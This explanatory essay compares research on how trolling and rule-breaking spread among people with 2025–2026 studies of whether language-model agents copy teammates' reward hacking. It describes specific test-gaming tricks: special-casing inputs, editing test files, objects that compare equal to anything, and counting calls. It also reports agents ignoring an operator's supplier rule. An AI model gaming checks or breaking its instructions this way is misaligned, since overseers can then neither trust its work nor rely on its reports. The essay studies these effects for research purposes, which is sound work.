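# Do language-model agents pick up rule-breaking from one another, as people do from trolling?

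## The question and the terms it needs

Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour because individuals observe it in others. For example, people who read troll posts in online discussions become more likely to write them. Troll posts fall outside a community's accepted bounds through flaming, swearing, personal attacks or deliberate derailing. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts as well as answers. Agents now read one another's messages and work, much as commenters read a thread. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test directly whether agents pick up rule-breaking from what they read.

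Two studies show what such a test looks like. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) had paid participants comment on a news article about a presidential primary. The top three comments already there were troll posts, one of them calling a candidate "a Wall Street sellout". In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 17 experiments around an agent that has a programming problem to solve and instructions not to game the tests that check its code. Before submitting its work, the agent opens a file of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, which includes code that games a test and is labelled "accepted".

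Both the commenter and the agent face a norm violation, an act that breaks a rule or standard the group has stated or plainly holds. Having another's violation in view before acting is exposure. The question is how much exposure changes the chance of a further violation:

effect of exposure = P(violation after exposure) − P(violation without exposure), all else equal

When the difference is positive in agents whose underlying model has not changed, it is drift.

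### What the comparison requires

Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines a contagion effect in this way, as a contrast between two counterfactual outcomes, what one individual would do if another's earlier behaviour took one value and what the same individual would do if it took a different value. Only one of these outcomes happens for any person, so Cheng and colleagues had to compare people who saw troll posts with other people who saw harmless ones. Agents suit the question better in this respect, because researchers can restart an agent from otherwise identical text as often as their budget allows, with or without the violation in view. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put the same purchase request to each model 25 times under each set of conditions.

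"All else equal" leaves the baseline unspecified. An agent that sees no cheating may be working alone, may have an empty file to read, or may have a file full of honest work, and the size of the effect depends on which of these is the baseline. With several teammates, exposure has to be defined by what all of them do, because what an agent would do "if teammate A had cheated" has no definite answer until B's and C's behaviour is also fixed. Ogburn thinks most studies of contagion in social networks overlook this.

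Studies also report the effect on different scales. Rises from 2% to 10% and from 40% to 48% are both eight percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of a violation by about 5.4 and the second by only 1.4. A large odds ratio can therefore reflect a small absolute change when violations are initially rare.

Agents that read each other are also not independent observations. Ogburn corrects for this by treating n correlated observations as carrying the information of a smaller "effective" sample. If every pair in a team of 16 agents has a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.2), or 4. Counting such a team as 16 independent cases will greatly overstate the certainty of a study's results.

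### How agents read one another

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Given some text, the model produces more text. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and every agent in Vaid's experiments ran on a released model with fixed weights. The context does change from one use to the next. It is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, files the agent has opened, the results of commands it has run, and other agents' messages. The operator usually writes the opening part, the system prompt, which gives the agent its role and its rules. In the experiments of Okamoto and colleagues, the system prompt described to a purchasing agent an environmental regulation on certified suppliers, and the certified suppliers on its list cost nearly twice as much as the others.

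Ordinary software, known as a harness or scaffolding, feeds the model text and carries out its commands. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model. If that is right, exposure to rule-breaking can affect an agent only through text. A person may stay angry for an hour after leaving an ugly thread, but an agent that starts a new session keeps nothing from the old one except what was saved in a file or memory that the new session reads.

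Other agents' work enters the context through three main arrangements:

- In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, had each coding agent use submissions from the preceding agent as references for its own.
- A shared record is a file, chat or memory in which agents see what other agents submitted. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a version with no coordinator, in which every agent reads from and writes to one common store.
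- An open feed resembles social media. On Moltbook, a network whose accounts are agents, they post, comment and vote.

The arrangement affects how an agent encounters another agent's violation. In a chain, the agent receives it as material to build on. In a shared record, every member of the team can open it, and it may come with a verdict attached. On a feed, it is one remark among many, read only by those who happen to be looking. Some systems block such exposure altogether. In Anthropic's own coding product, each subordinate agent works in a separate context and returns only a digest of its findings to a lead agent, so one subordinate may never see how another got its result.

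### Reward hacking

Most of the agent experiments use reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the work. This violation has no close counterpart in a comment thread. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made it visible by taking programming problems that came with automatic tests and altering a test so that it contradicted the problem. For example, if the description implies that a function f should return 4 when given 2, the altered test checks that f(2) equals 5, so every correct program fails.

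An agent can still pass by writing code that returns 5 when the input is 2 and follows the description for every other input. It can also edit the test file, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or make the function count its calls and change its answer based on the count. Zhong and colleagues saw models use all four tricks. They had told the agents to put the description ahead of the tests, so any pass means the agent broke its instructions. Vaid took his problems from this collection and included the same rule in every agent's instructions. He also told agents that if they could not complete the task as specified, they should write ABORT and explain why.

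### What others do and what others approve

When a teammate cheats and the cheat is accepted, other agents get information about two kinds of norms. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most others do, from injunctive norms, what most others approve or disapprove of. Handbills strewn across a parking garage show that people litter there, although nearly everyone who parks there would say that littering is wrong. Descriptive norms influence people by suggesting what is likely to work ("it must be a sensible thing to do"), while injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of social reward or punishment.

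In the shared file, the cheating code is evidence of what a teammate did, and the word "accepted" is evidence of approval. Vaid discusses the two together under descriptive norms, but in the 1990 terminology the label is closer to an injunctive norm. It is an unusual one, because the approval comes from a program that accepts any code that passes the visible tests, and it contradicts the written rule in the agent's instructions. On many feeds, by contrast, an agent can see plenty of what others do but very little of what they disapprove of. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, found downvotes nearly absent and no evidence of agents enforcing community norms.

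One violation does not establish a descriptive norm. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that seeing one person litter in a spotless garage would make onlookers litter less, because the act draws attention to how clean everyone else has left the place. If people simply imitated what they saw, they would litter more whether the garage was clean or dirty. Showing an agent one cheat among six honest submissions therefore tests something different from showing it one cheat alone.

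The term "norm" can describe how a language model behaves, even though the model has no standing to protect. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models go along with others because the others may be right or in order to fit in. Up to five showed tendencies toward both. This finding is about behaviour, and a model doesn't need to want anyone's good opinion to behave this way.

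### Four explanations that look alike

If a log shows that agents who had seen a cheat cheated more often than agents who had not, that alone does not establish contagion. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why with the question parents ask children: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him (social contagion), because the bridge they are both standing on is collapsing (a shared cause), or because they became friends through a shared liking for jumping off bridges (homophily). For agents, we need to add a possibility that Shalizi and Thomas do not list, which is that Ian learned a usable method because Joey showed him a safe way down.

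A shared cause is the easiest of these to overlook among agents. A provoking article can make every commenter hostile, and a test that no honest code can pass pushes every agent toward the same few tricks. Copies of one model also tend to act alike without influencing one another. When Anthropic set 30 agents running the same model to build a game, all starting at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Someone reading the log afterwards could have thought the agents were copying one another. An experiment can test for a shared cause by keeping the task and model fixed and removing only the violation from the record the agents see. If agents cheat just as often after seeing a record without violations, the task was responsible. Ideally that record contains honest attempts that failed the same test, because agents could infer from repeated failures alone that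 the task is hard.

Homophily is harder to deal with. In Ogburn's example, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because recent injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat gains weight, and some months later so does Lee. The injuries caused both the friendship and the weight gain, but the delay makes it look as though Lee caught it from Pat. Shalizi and Thomas show that this problem is general. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden traits, which are a clue to Ian's because friends tend to be alike. Ian's traits in turn help to predict what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for their earlier behaviour does not remove the problem, because the same trait can take effect at different speeds in different people, as the injuries did in Pat and Lee.

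Randomly assigning who sees whom solves this problem. Where that is impossible, Shalizi and Thomas show that the effect becomes identifiable if the analyst can observe the traits that drive either the behaviour or the choice of friends. Laboratory studies of agents have an advantage here that studies of people rarely have, because the experimenter knows each agent's model and can read its entire context. An outsider studying a public feed lacks this information. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measured how far accounts in a social network of language models linked to others like themselves. This measure can reveal clustering, but not whether the links or the similarity came first.

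Random assignment doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent only learned a method. Exposure does cause the later cheating, but perhaps only because the teammate's code contained a trick that the agent had not found. To test this, an experimenter can show the same code as an anonymous snippet, with no hint that a teammate used it. If cheating rises just as much, learning the method explains the effect. If cheating rises more when the code carries a teammate's name, the fact that another agent cheated also matters, and the additional increase is social contagion in the strict sense. The experimenter can also do the opposite, telling the agent that a teammate cheated without showing the code.

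The same ambiguity affects negative results. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to copy a cheat because it cannot recognise or implement the trick, not only because its training has made it unwilling. For whoever runs the system, cheating with a method learned from another agent is still drift and does the same damage. But it is weaker evidence that agents resemble people who troll after reading other people's trolling, because people already know how to insult strangers.

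### Hostile speech and cheating on tasks

Trolling is hostile speech, while most of the controlled evidence on agents concerns cheating. The two differ in what the violator gains. On an impossible task, only a dishonest program passes, so cheating brings the agent closer to its assigned goal. Similarly, the purchasing agent that ignores an environmental rule saves its employer money. Agents seem to gain much less from hostility. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, 80% of the accounts that had posted something toxic received slightly more engagement on their other posts than on their toxic ones.

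Cheating is also easier to count reliably than hostility. A faulty test gives a fairly clear criterion for cheating, though not a perfect one. In Vaid's first experiment, about a fifth of the submissions that his automatic detector flagged turned out not to be cheats, and he revised the detector before continuing. Hostility has no such criterion, and studies measure it in different ways. *Form Without Function* sorts posts into five levels of toxicity, while Cheng and colleagues had two experts label comments as trolling or not. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, applied two automatic detectors to the same messages and got substantially different results. Under both detectors, conversations with more toxic users also contained more toxic replies from the model, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. These correlations could reflect drift,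 but they could equally reflect a shared cause, such as an ugly subject or a user who asked for something offensive.

Evidence about cheating therefore transfers poorly to incivility, and vice versa. If an agent copies a teammate's cheat, it may have wanted the passing grade, so we can infer little about how it would answer an insult. An agent that stays civil in a hostile thread may still special-case a test once a teammate has shown it how.

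## What seeing trolling and rule-breaking does to people

Research on people covers both hostile speech and cheating, though rarely in the same study. The main source on hostile speech is Cheng and colleagues, who ran an experiment and analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com. To study other violations, researchers have left litter in garages, put graffiti on walls and hired an actor to cheat on a test, then counted how many onlookers broke a rule themselves. People who saw a violation were usually more likely to break a rule. But the effects vary greatly in size, and some of the largest shrank or vanished in bigger replications. A single violation in an otherwise orderly place sometimes made people behave better.

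### An experiment on mood and troll posts

Cheng and colleagues wanted to separate two possible causes of trolling, a person's mood on arrival and what others have already written. They recruited 667 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $2.

Participants first had five minutes to take a 15-question quiz that was either easy (unscramble "PAPHY") or hard (unscramble "DEANYON"). Everyone then saw their score next to an "average" that the researchers had fixed at eight. People averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one, and a mood questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left them angrier, more tense and more tired.

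Everyone then read the same political article and had to leave at least one comment. Some participants found three troll posts at the top of the discussion, and others found three harmless comments. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the discussion for each combination of quiz and opening comments, 32 in all, so that one person's outburst could spoil only one of them. Two experts then labelled the 791 resulting comments without knowing which condition each came from. The share they labelled as trolling was:

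| | Harmless opening comments | Troll opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz (good mood) | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz (bad mood) | 49% | 68% |

Exposure therefore raised the share of troll posts by 12 percentage points among people in a good mood and 19 points among people in a bad one. Cheng and colleagues report their results as odds, the number of troll posts per non-troll post. Bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and seeing troll posts at the top raised them by 68%. However, the rise from 35% to 47% among people in a good mood increases the share of troll posts by only about a third.

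Bad mood might also make people more susceptible to the trolling they read. If the two effects were independent, so that their odds multiplied, about 61% of comments would be trolling when people were in a bad mood and had seen trolling. The actual figure was 68%, but the interaction was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that mood and exposure each matter, but not that either amplifies the other. Exposure also affected people in a good mood, so the top row of the table is the closest human comparison for an agent that has no mood.

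These effects are causal, because the researchers decided who took which quiz and who saw which comments. It is less certain how far they generalise. All participants read the same article, about whether women should vote for Hillary Clinton, and had to comment on it, whereas a reader put off by an ugly thread can normally leave. The definition of trolling was also broad. The experts counted sarcasm and off-topic remarks, including a prediction that Ted Cruz might well become president, which helps explain why they classed a third of the comments as trolling even under the mildest conditions. A narrower measure, the share of negative words in what people wrote, also showed a statistically significant effect of exposure to troll posts, but not of mood. Among people in a good mood, that share was 1.1% after harmless comments and 2.3% after troll posts.

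It is less clear why seeing troll posts makes people more likely to troll. Cheng and colleagues suggest that many readers react badly to the article but keep it to themselves, and that troll posts show them that others feel the same way, which makes it more acceptable to say so. Another possibility is that the troll posts make readers angry. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants filled in the mood questionnaire before they saw any comments. A language-model agent could also learn from a thread what is acceptable there, but the anger explanation may not apply to it.

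The experiment also provides little support for the idea that trolling builds on itself. A comment's position in the discussion had no significant effect on whether it was trolling, and across discussions of about 25 comments each, trolling neither died out nor clearly built up. Kubota (2017), writing for Stanford's news service, however, quotes the study's senior author, Jure Leskovec, describing "a spiral of negativity" in which one cranky person can set off a cascade.

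### Sixteen million comments on CNN.com

Cheng and colleagues studied trolling outside the laboratory using a complete record of CNN.com comments from December 2012 to August 2013, supplied by Disqus, the company that ran the comment section. Readers had flagged 3.5% of all comments for abuse, and the researchers treated these as trolling. Users with no earlier flagged comment wrote 26% of the flagged ones, so a small group of habitual trolls can't account for all of the trolling.

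Many trolling comments go unflagged. The two experts labelled a sample of 500 comments, half of them flagged. They judged 94% of the flagged comments to be trolling, but these made up only 66% of all the comments they judged to be trolling. This implies that they also judged almost half of the unflagged comments to be trolling. Flag rates are therefore far lower than trolling rates, so the percentages from CNN.com are not comparable with those in the experiment.

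The clearest pattern was that a comment was more likely to be flagged when more of the comments before it had been. The researchers looked at threads made up of one top-level comment and its replies, and calculated the chance that the fifth comment would be flagged when its writer was new to the thread. The chance was 2% if none of the first four comments had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. When exactly one of the first four had been flagged, the fifth was more likely to be flagged if the flagged comment was the fourth than if it was the first.

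In discussions that began with a flagged comment, readers flagged 3.1% of later comments by other people, compared with 1.7% in similar discussions that began with an unflagged one. A smaller gap remained in the second half of the discussions (2.1% against 1.3%).

All of this evidence is observational, and the jump from 2% to 49% is much too large to attribute to contagion alone. If four people in a row have had comments flagged, the thread is probably about something that makes everyone angry, and it may attract people who enjoy a fight. Cheng and colleagues removed some of these shared causes by matching discussions by topic, day of the week and length, and by comparing threads under the same article. Even under the same article, readers flagged 9.6% of later comments when the top comment had a flag and 5.9% when it did not. The subject of the particular thread and the people it attracted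 could still explain that difference. A reader who reports one comment may also go on to report its neighbours, in which case nearby comments would share flags even if no writer had influenced another.

On CNN.com, when the first three comments in a discussion all had flags, readers flagged 7.1% of the later comments, compared with 1.7% when none of the three did. The odds of a flag were about 4.4 times as high. In the experiment, having troll posts as the first three comments multiplied the odds of trolling by only 1.7. Some of this gap may come from the different ways of measuring trolling, but we would also expect a gap if shared causes and self-selection produced much of the pattern on CNN.com.

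#### Carry-over into new discussions

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether trolling carries over from one discussion to the next. They paired users from the same discussion who, before it, had written the same number of comments and had never been flagged, then checked whether each user's next comment in a different discussion was flagged. Users who had just written a flagged comment were flagged again 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the users they were paired with. Users who had only taken part in a thread containing someone else's flagged comment were flagged 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.7%.

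Only the second of these results concerns exposure, and the difference is half a percentage point. The larger difference compares people who have just trolled with people who have not, so it partly reflects existing differences between the two groups, even though no one in either had a record. People who like heated threads may also go from one to another, which would look like carry-over even if the first thread had no lasting effect on them.

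After a flagged comment, a user's next comment was most likely to be flagged if it came within five minutes, and the chance fell as the gap grew. This fits the idea that anger cools, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people with more self-control may wait longer before they post again. Their other indirect evidence on mood is weak, because the same users had 4.1% of their morning comments flagged and 4.3% of their late-night ones.

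#### Predicting who will troll

Finally, the researchers built a statistical model to predict which comments readers would flag. They scored it by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen flagged comment above a randomly chosen unflagged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
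| Topic of the article | 0.58 |
| The user's recent comments elsewhere | 0.60 |
| The user's identity | 0.66 |
| The user's whole record of flags | 0.66 |
| The preceding comments in the discussion | 0.74 |
| Everything together | 0.78 |

The preceding comments predicted trolling better than the writer's identity did, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that trolling depends more on the situation than on personality. The result counts against the view that trolls are simply born that way, but it does not measure how much the comments influenced the writer, because they also reflect how heated the subject is and what kind of people the thread has attracted. It probably also understates the effect of mood, which the researchers could only guess at from timestamps and recent comments. When they manipulated mood directly in the experiment, its effect was somewhat larger than that of the troll posts.

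Over the nine months, the share of flagged comments rose from about 3% in the first half to 4% in the second. This rise could come from trolling spreading between users or from an influx of newcomers who are easier to provoke. People online also don't always follow a bad example. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment that manipulated the first votes an article received, in which the community tended to correct undeserved downvotes. They also cite studies of users who answered trolls with sympathy, apologies or jokes, although these replies were rarer.

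### Litter, graffiti and theft

Offline experiments can control what people see more tightly than a news site can. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that a lone violation in an orderly setting reduces further ones, and tested this on 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage. Each visitor encountered an accomplice of the researchers, who either dropped a handbill on the floor or just walked by. Visitors then found an identical handbill on their windscreen, with no bin in sight.

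When the garage was already full of litter, seeing the stranger litter raised the share of visitors who littered from 32% to 54%. When the garage was clean, seeing the stranger litter lowered the share from 14% to 6%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

A larger study in a women's dormitory gave stronger evidence of the reversal. The researchers put fliers in the mailboxes of 484 residents and watched whether the residents dropped them. In a clean mailroom, 10.7% did. Only 3.6% did when a single hollowed-out watermelon rind lay on the floor, but 26.7% did when the rind lay among a lot of other litter. At an amusement park, littering fell from 18% on a clean path to 10% on a path with one handbill, then reached about 40% with eight or more, although the initial fall could have been due to chance.

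The finding that people litter more as litter builds up is better supported than the finding that they litter less when they see a single piece. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text from an open-science organisation, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, but even a single piece could lead people to litter more. The CNN.com data don't show a dip either, since one flagged comment went with a higher chance of another. A decrease after a single violation is worth testing for in agents, but it hasn't been reliably established in people.

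#### Does one kind of violation lead to another?

Cialdini's visitors saw litter and then littered. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, asked whether seeing people break one rule makes others break a different one. They were testing the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible signs of disorder, such as graffiti and litter, invite more disorder and petty crime. They ran six field experiments in Groningen, in the Netherlands, in which an observer out of sight counted violations by passers-by:

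| Violation that people saw or heard | Violation that the researchers counted | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Walking through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | Littering | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with €5 inside | 13% | 27% |
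| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with €5 inside | 13% | 25% |

Imitation can't easily explain these results, because nobody saw anyone steal an envelope. Keizer and colleagues argue that people usually balance a wish to behave properly against wishes for comfort and gain. Evidence that others have ignored a rule weakens the wish to behave properly, so the other wishes have more influence. On this account, seeing graffiti makes a person care a little less about rules in general, without teaching them anything about stealing. If agents worked in a similar way, reading a rude message might make them more likely to cheat on a test.

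The theft results are statistically the weakest. For the mailbox surrounded by litter, the paper reports a test statistic of 3.545 and a probability of 0.047, but under the usual chi-square test that statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.06. *Broken windows mediocre methods and substandard statistics*, a critique of this line of experiments, also objects to confounding factors, possible observer bias and the absence of scoring protocols. An observer who can see the graffiti knows which result the experiment is supposed to produce, and that knowledge could affect the count if there are no fixed rules for what counts as a violation.

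Other researchers also found the effect, but with limits. Torgler (2010), in *Comment on "The Spreading of Disorder"*, criticised the original studies, then presented new evidence, designed to answer the criticism, that violations of one norm do weaken other norms. Keuschnigg and Wolbring, in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, ran three field experiments and found that disorder spread only where people had little to lose by breaking the rule. The effect was stronger in neighbourhoods with high social capital, where residents have closer ties and litter is presumably more out of place. In the largest follow-up, *Revisiting Broken Windows*, Volker (2017) ran 84 experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. The effects were smaller than Keizer and colleagues had reported, and they depended on both the neighbourhood and the person.

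In Seattle, the effect on theft disappeared. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left envelopes with a visible $5 bill near mailboxes and recorded 2,786 passers-by. In clean surroundings, 1.6% of them stole the envelope, compared with 1.8% among litter and graffiti. Although thefts were rare, the data are hard to reconcile with the original result. They allow for an increase in the odds of theft of up to about 85%, whereas the odds in Groningen rose about two and a half times when there was graffiti on the mailbox. One practical difference is that Keizer's envelope hung from the mailbox, while Lanfear's lay on the pavement, where 90% of people walked past it.

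Disorder did reduce the share of people in Seattle who picked up the envelope and posted it, from 10.0% to 6.2%. Lanfear shows how easily a researcher could mistake this for an increase in crime. If we leave out everyone who walked past, thieves make up 14% of the remaining people in clean surroundings and 22% in disorderly ones, even though the chance that a passer-by would steal barely changed. Experiments on agents can go wrong in the same way. An agent in Vaid's experiments could solve the task honestly, cheat, or write ABORT, so a rise in cheating as a share of completed tasks might only mean that more of the honest agents had given up.

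Daniel O'Brien and others reject the broken windows theory more generally. They concluded that disorder in a neighbourhood does not cause people to break the law or commit more crimes (as reported by Northeastern University, 2019). Their conclusion is about how a neighbourhood affects the people in it, whereas the field experiments measure what someone does in the minutes after seeing a violation. Both can be right if the immediate effect is small and passes quickly.

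### Who broke the rule

Who breaks the rule may also matter. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, and 50 cents for each one they solved. In one group, an experimenter checked the answers. In the others, students counted their own correct answers, shredded the worksheet and paid themselves from an envelope, so nobody could catch them cheating. Students who used the shredder reported solving over 50% more puzzles than students whose work was checked.

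In two further groups, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, shredded his worksheet and left with all the money. Everyone could tell that he was lying. He wore a plain T-shirt in one group, while in the other a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt marked him as an outsider. Compared with students who had the shredder but no actor, students cheated more after seeing the apparent insider and less after seeing the outsider. Nine of 37 students (24.3%) copied the insider by claiming to have solved all 20 puzzles, but only one of 28 (3.6%) copied the outsider.

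The design separates three explanations that are usually hard to tell apart. If students had simply learned from the actor that cheating was safe, they should have cheated more whether he was an insider or an outsider, because he got away with it both times. If seeing a blatant cheat reminds people of their own standards, they should have cheated less in both cases. Only an explanation based on group norms predicts that cheating would rise after an insider's example and fall after an outsider's.

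The researchers assigned conditions to 12 whole sessions, about three per condition, but their statistical tests treat students in the same session as independent observations, which overstates the certainty of the results. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a page that records where the paper's data came from, Ayal and Ariely both state that they never had the raw data and that no data are available for reproducing the results.

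Ayal points to other studies that he regards as conceptual replications. In one by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall (2022), immoral behaviour by a member of their own group encouraged people to behave immorally, as long as it wasn't too extreme, while the same behaviour by an outsider made them behave better. This is close to the original finding. In another, by Aksoy and Palma (2019), people cheated more when members of their own group could see them than when outsiders could, but that study tested the effect of who is watching rather than whose cheating people have seen. Ayal also lists the clean-garage experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, although the litterer was a stranger and the researchers did not vary the litterer's group. The 2009 paper describes the garage result the wrong way round, with a litterer increasing littering in clean surroundings.

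### Approval and disapproval

None of these experiments showed people a violation with a clear mark of approval, like the word "accepted" beside the cheating code in Vaid's shared file, but several varied signs of disapproval. Cialdini and colleagues tried this after wind blew the litter in their garage into a neat line against a wall and almost nobody added to it. They suspected that visitors thought someone had been sweeping. In a follow-up with 127 visitors, they either scattered the litter or swept it into piles. When a stranger dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered among scattered litter but only 18% did so near the piles. When the stranger dropped nothing, sweeping made almost no difference (33% against 29%).

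Disapproval also seems to work in more settings than example does. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found that reminding people that others disapprove of littering reduced it in both clean and littered places, even when the reminder was given somewhere else. Drawing attention to what others do had a much less general effect.

But people can copy a violation without approving of it. Participants in the trolling experiment gave troll posts far fewer upvotes than harmless comments (36% against 90%), yet they trolled more after reading them. Permission also doesn't always encourage cheating. In a second experiment by Gino and colleagues, with 92 students, the actor only asked, "So, is it OK to cheat?" and the experimenter replied, "You can do whatever you want." Students who heard this cheated less than those who didn't. The researchers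 think the question reminded students of their own standards. This result has the same missing-data problem, so it is only a hint that a person and an agent might react differently to being told that cheating is fine.

### Conditions for spread in people

The studies measured six conditions that affect whether people follow a violation, with evidence of very uneven quality:

| Condition | Effect on people | Evidence |
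|---|---|---|
| Number | More violations in view lead to more violations, though one alone may reduce them | Experiments by Cialdini and colleagues; correlations on CNN.com |
| Nearness | A violation just before one's own comment predicts more than a distant one | Correlations on CNN.com only |
| Position | A violation at the start goes with more violations throughout | Correlations on CNN.com; no experiment compared early with late violations |
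| Mood | A bad mood increases trolling, with or without exposure | Experiment by Cheng and colleagues |
| Group membership | People follow insiders and may distance themselves from outsiders | Experiment by Gino and colleagues, with no data available; related later studies |
| Approval | Visible disapproval reduces violations; the effect of open approval is unclear | Experiments by Cialdini and colleagues on disapproval |

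Mood is the only one of these factors that a person brings from outside the discussion. The other five can be written into the text an agent reads: how many teammates cheated, where their work appears in the file, which team they belong to and what verdict their work received. An experimenter can therefore vary each of the five for agents while holding the others fixed. This includes nearness and position, for which the human evidence is only correlational.

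## Threshold and contagion models of how misconduct spreads among people

Cheng and colleagues measured how three troll posts change what the next commenter writes. Whether trolling then takes over a discussion is a separate question, because each new troll post also exposes later commenters to trolling. Sociologists have built models that use how individuals respond to what others are doing to work out how the whole group ends up behaving.

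### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must already have joined in before that person does. Its main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as the crowd grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. People with a lot to lose have high thresholds, while an "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot even if no one else has started.

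Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one person.

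The two crowds have almost the same average threshold (49.50 and 49.51). Granovetter suggests that newspapers would nevertheless describe the first as "a crowd of radicals" and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He concludes that inferring individuals' dispositions from their group's behavior is risky.

Chance can produce the same contrast. Suppose that each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a large city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in just over half of the crowds, at most one person riots, even though all the crowds come from the same population. If teams of agents behave similarly, a single run in which every agent cheats, or none does, is weak evidence of how prone the agents are to cheating.

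#### Finding where a group settles

To find the outcome for any mix of thresholds, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) of the group is rioting now, the people rioting at the next step will be those whose thresholds that share satisfies:

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

This can be solved on a graph with the share already acting on the horizontal axis and the share who will act next on the vertical axis. The graph shows the curve F and the diagonal on which the two shares are equal. Each step goes from the current share up to the curve, then across to the diagonal, where the next step begins. Participation grows wherever the curve lies above the diagonal, and stops growing where the curve crosses the diagonal from above. If the curve later crosses back from below, that second crossing is a tipping point, and participation pushed past it will keep growing to the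 next stable level.

Small changes in the curve can therefore have large effects. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100, because the curve no longer meets the diagonal at the low level, where the growth would have stopped.

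Some of this sensitivity comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly and passes 50% at the threshold, and they let people drop out again. With the mean threshold at 25 and the standard deviation at 12.2, fixed thresholds led to nearly full participation in a quarter of simulated groups of 100 and to failure in the rest. With probabilistic thresholds, practically every group reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and filled the gap that had kept others from joining. Groups without an instigator could also start when someone joined by chance. Groups of ten, however, were still almost as unpredictable as with fixed thresholds.

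The probabilistic version is the better starting point for language models because their output is usually partly random. An agent may therefore cheat in one run and not in another with the same context. But many teams of agents are small, and the simulations suggest that their outcomes could still vary widely from run to run.

### Simple and complex contagion

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else. When people see only their own contacts, the outcome also depends on who is connected to whom. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish two kinds of spread that these connections affect in opposite ways.

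In a simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, one contact can be enough. If each exposure has an independent chance P of passing it on, the chance of catching it after E exposures is

1 − (1 − P)^E

In a simple contagion where each exposure has a 10% chance of passing on the behaviour, five exposures give a 41% chance, whether they come from one person or from five. In a complex contagion, a person must see the behaviour in at least two different people before adopting it. Centola and Macy give four possible reasons: joining may have fewer drawbacks when others have joined, a claim may be more credible from several people, several participants may make the behaviour seem legitimate, and excitement may build up in a crowd. The third reason fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that troll posts make rudeness seem more acceptable.

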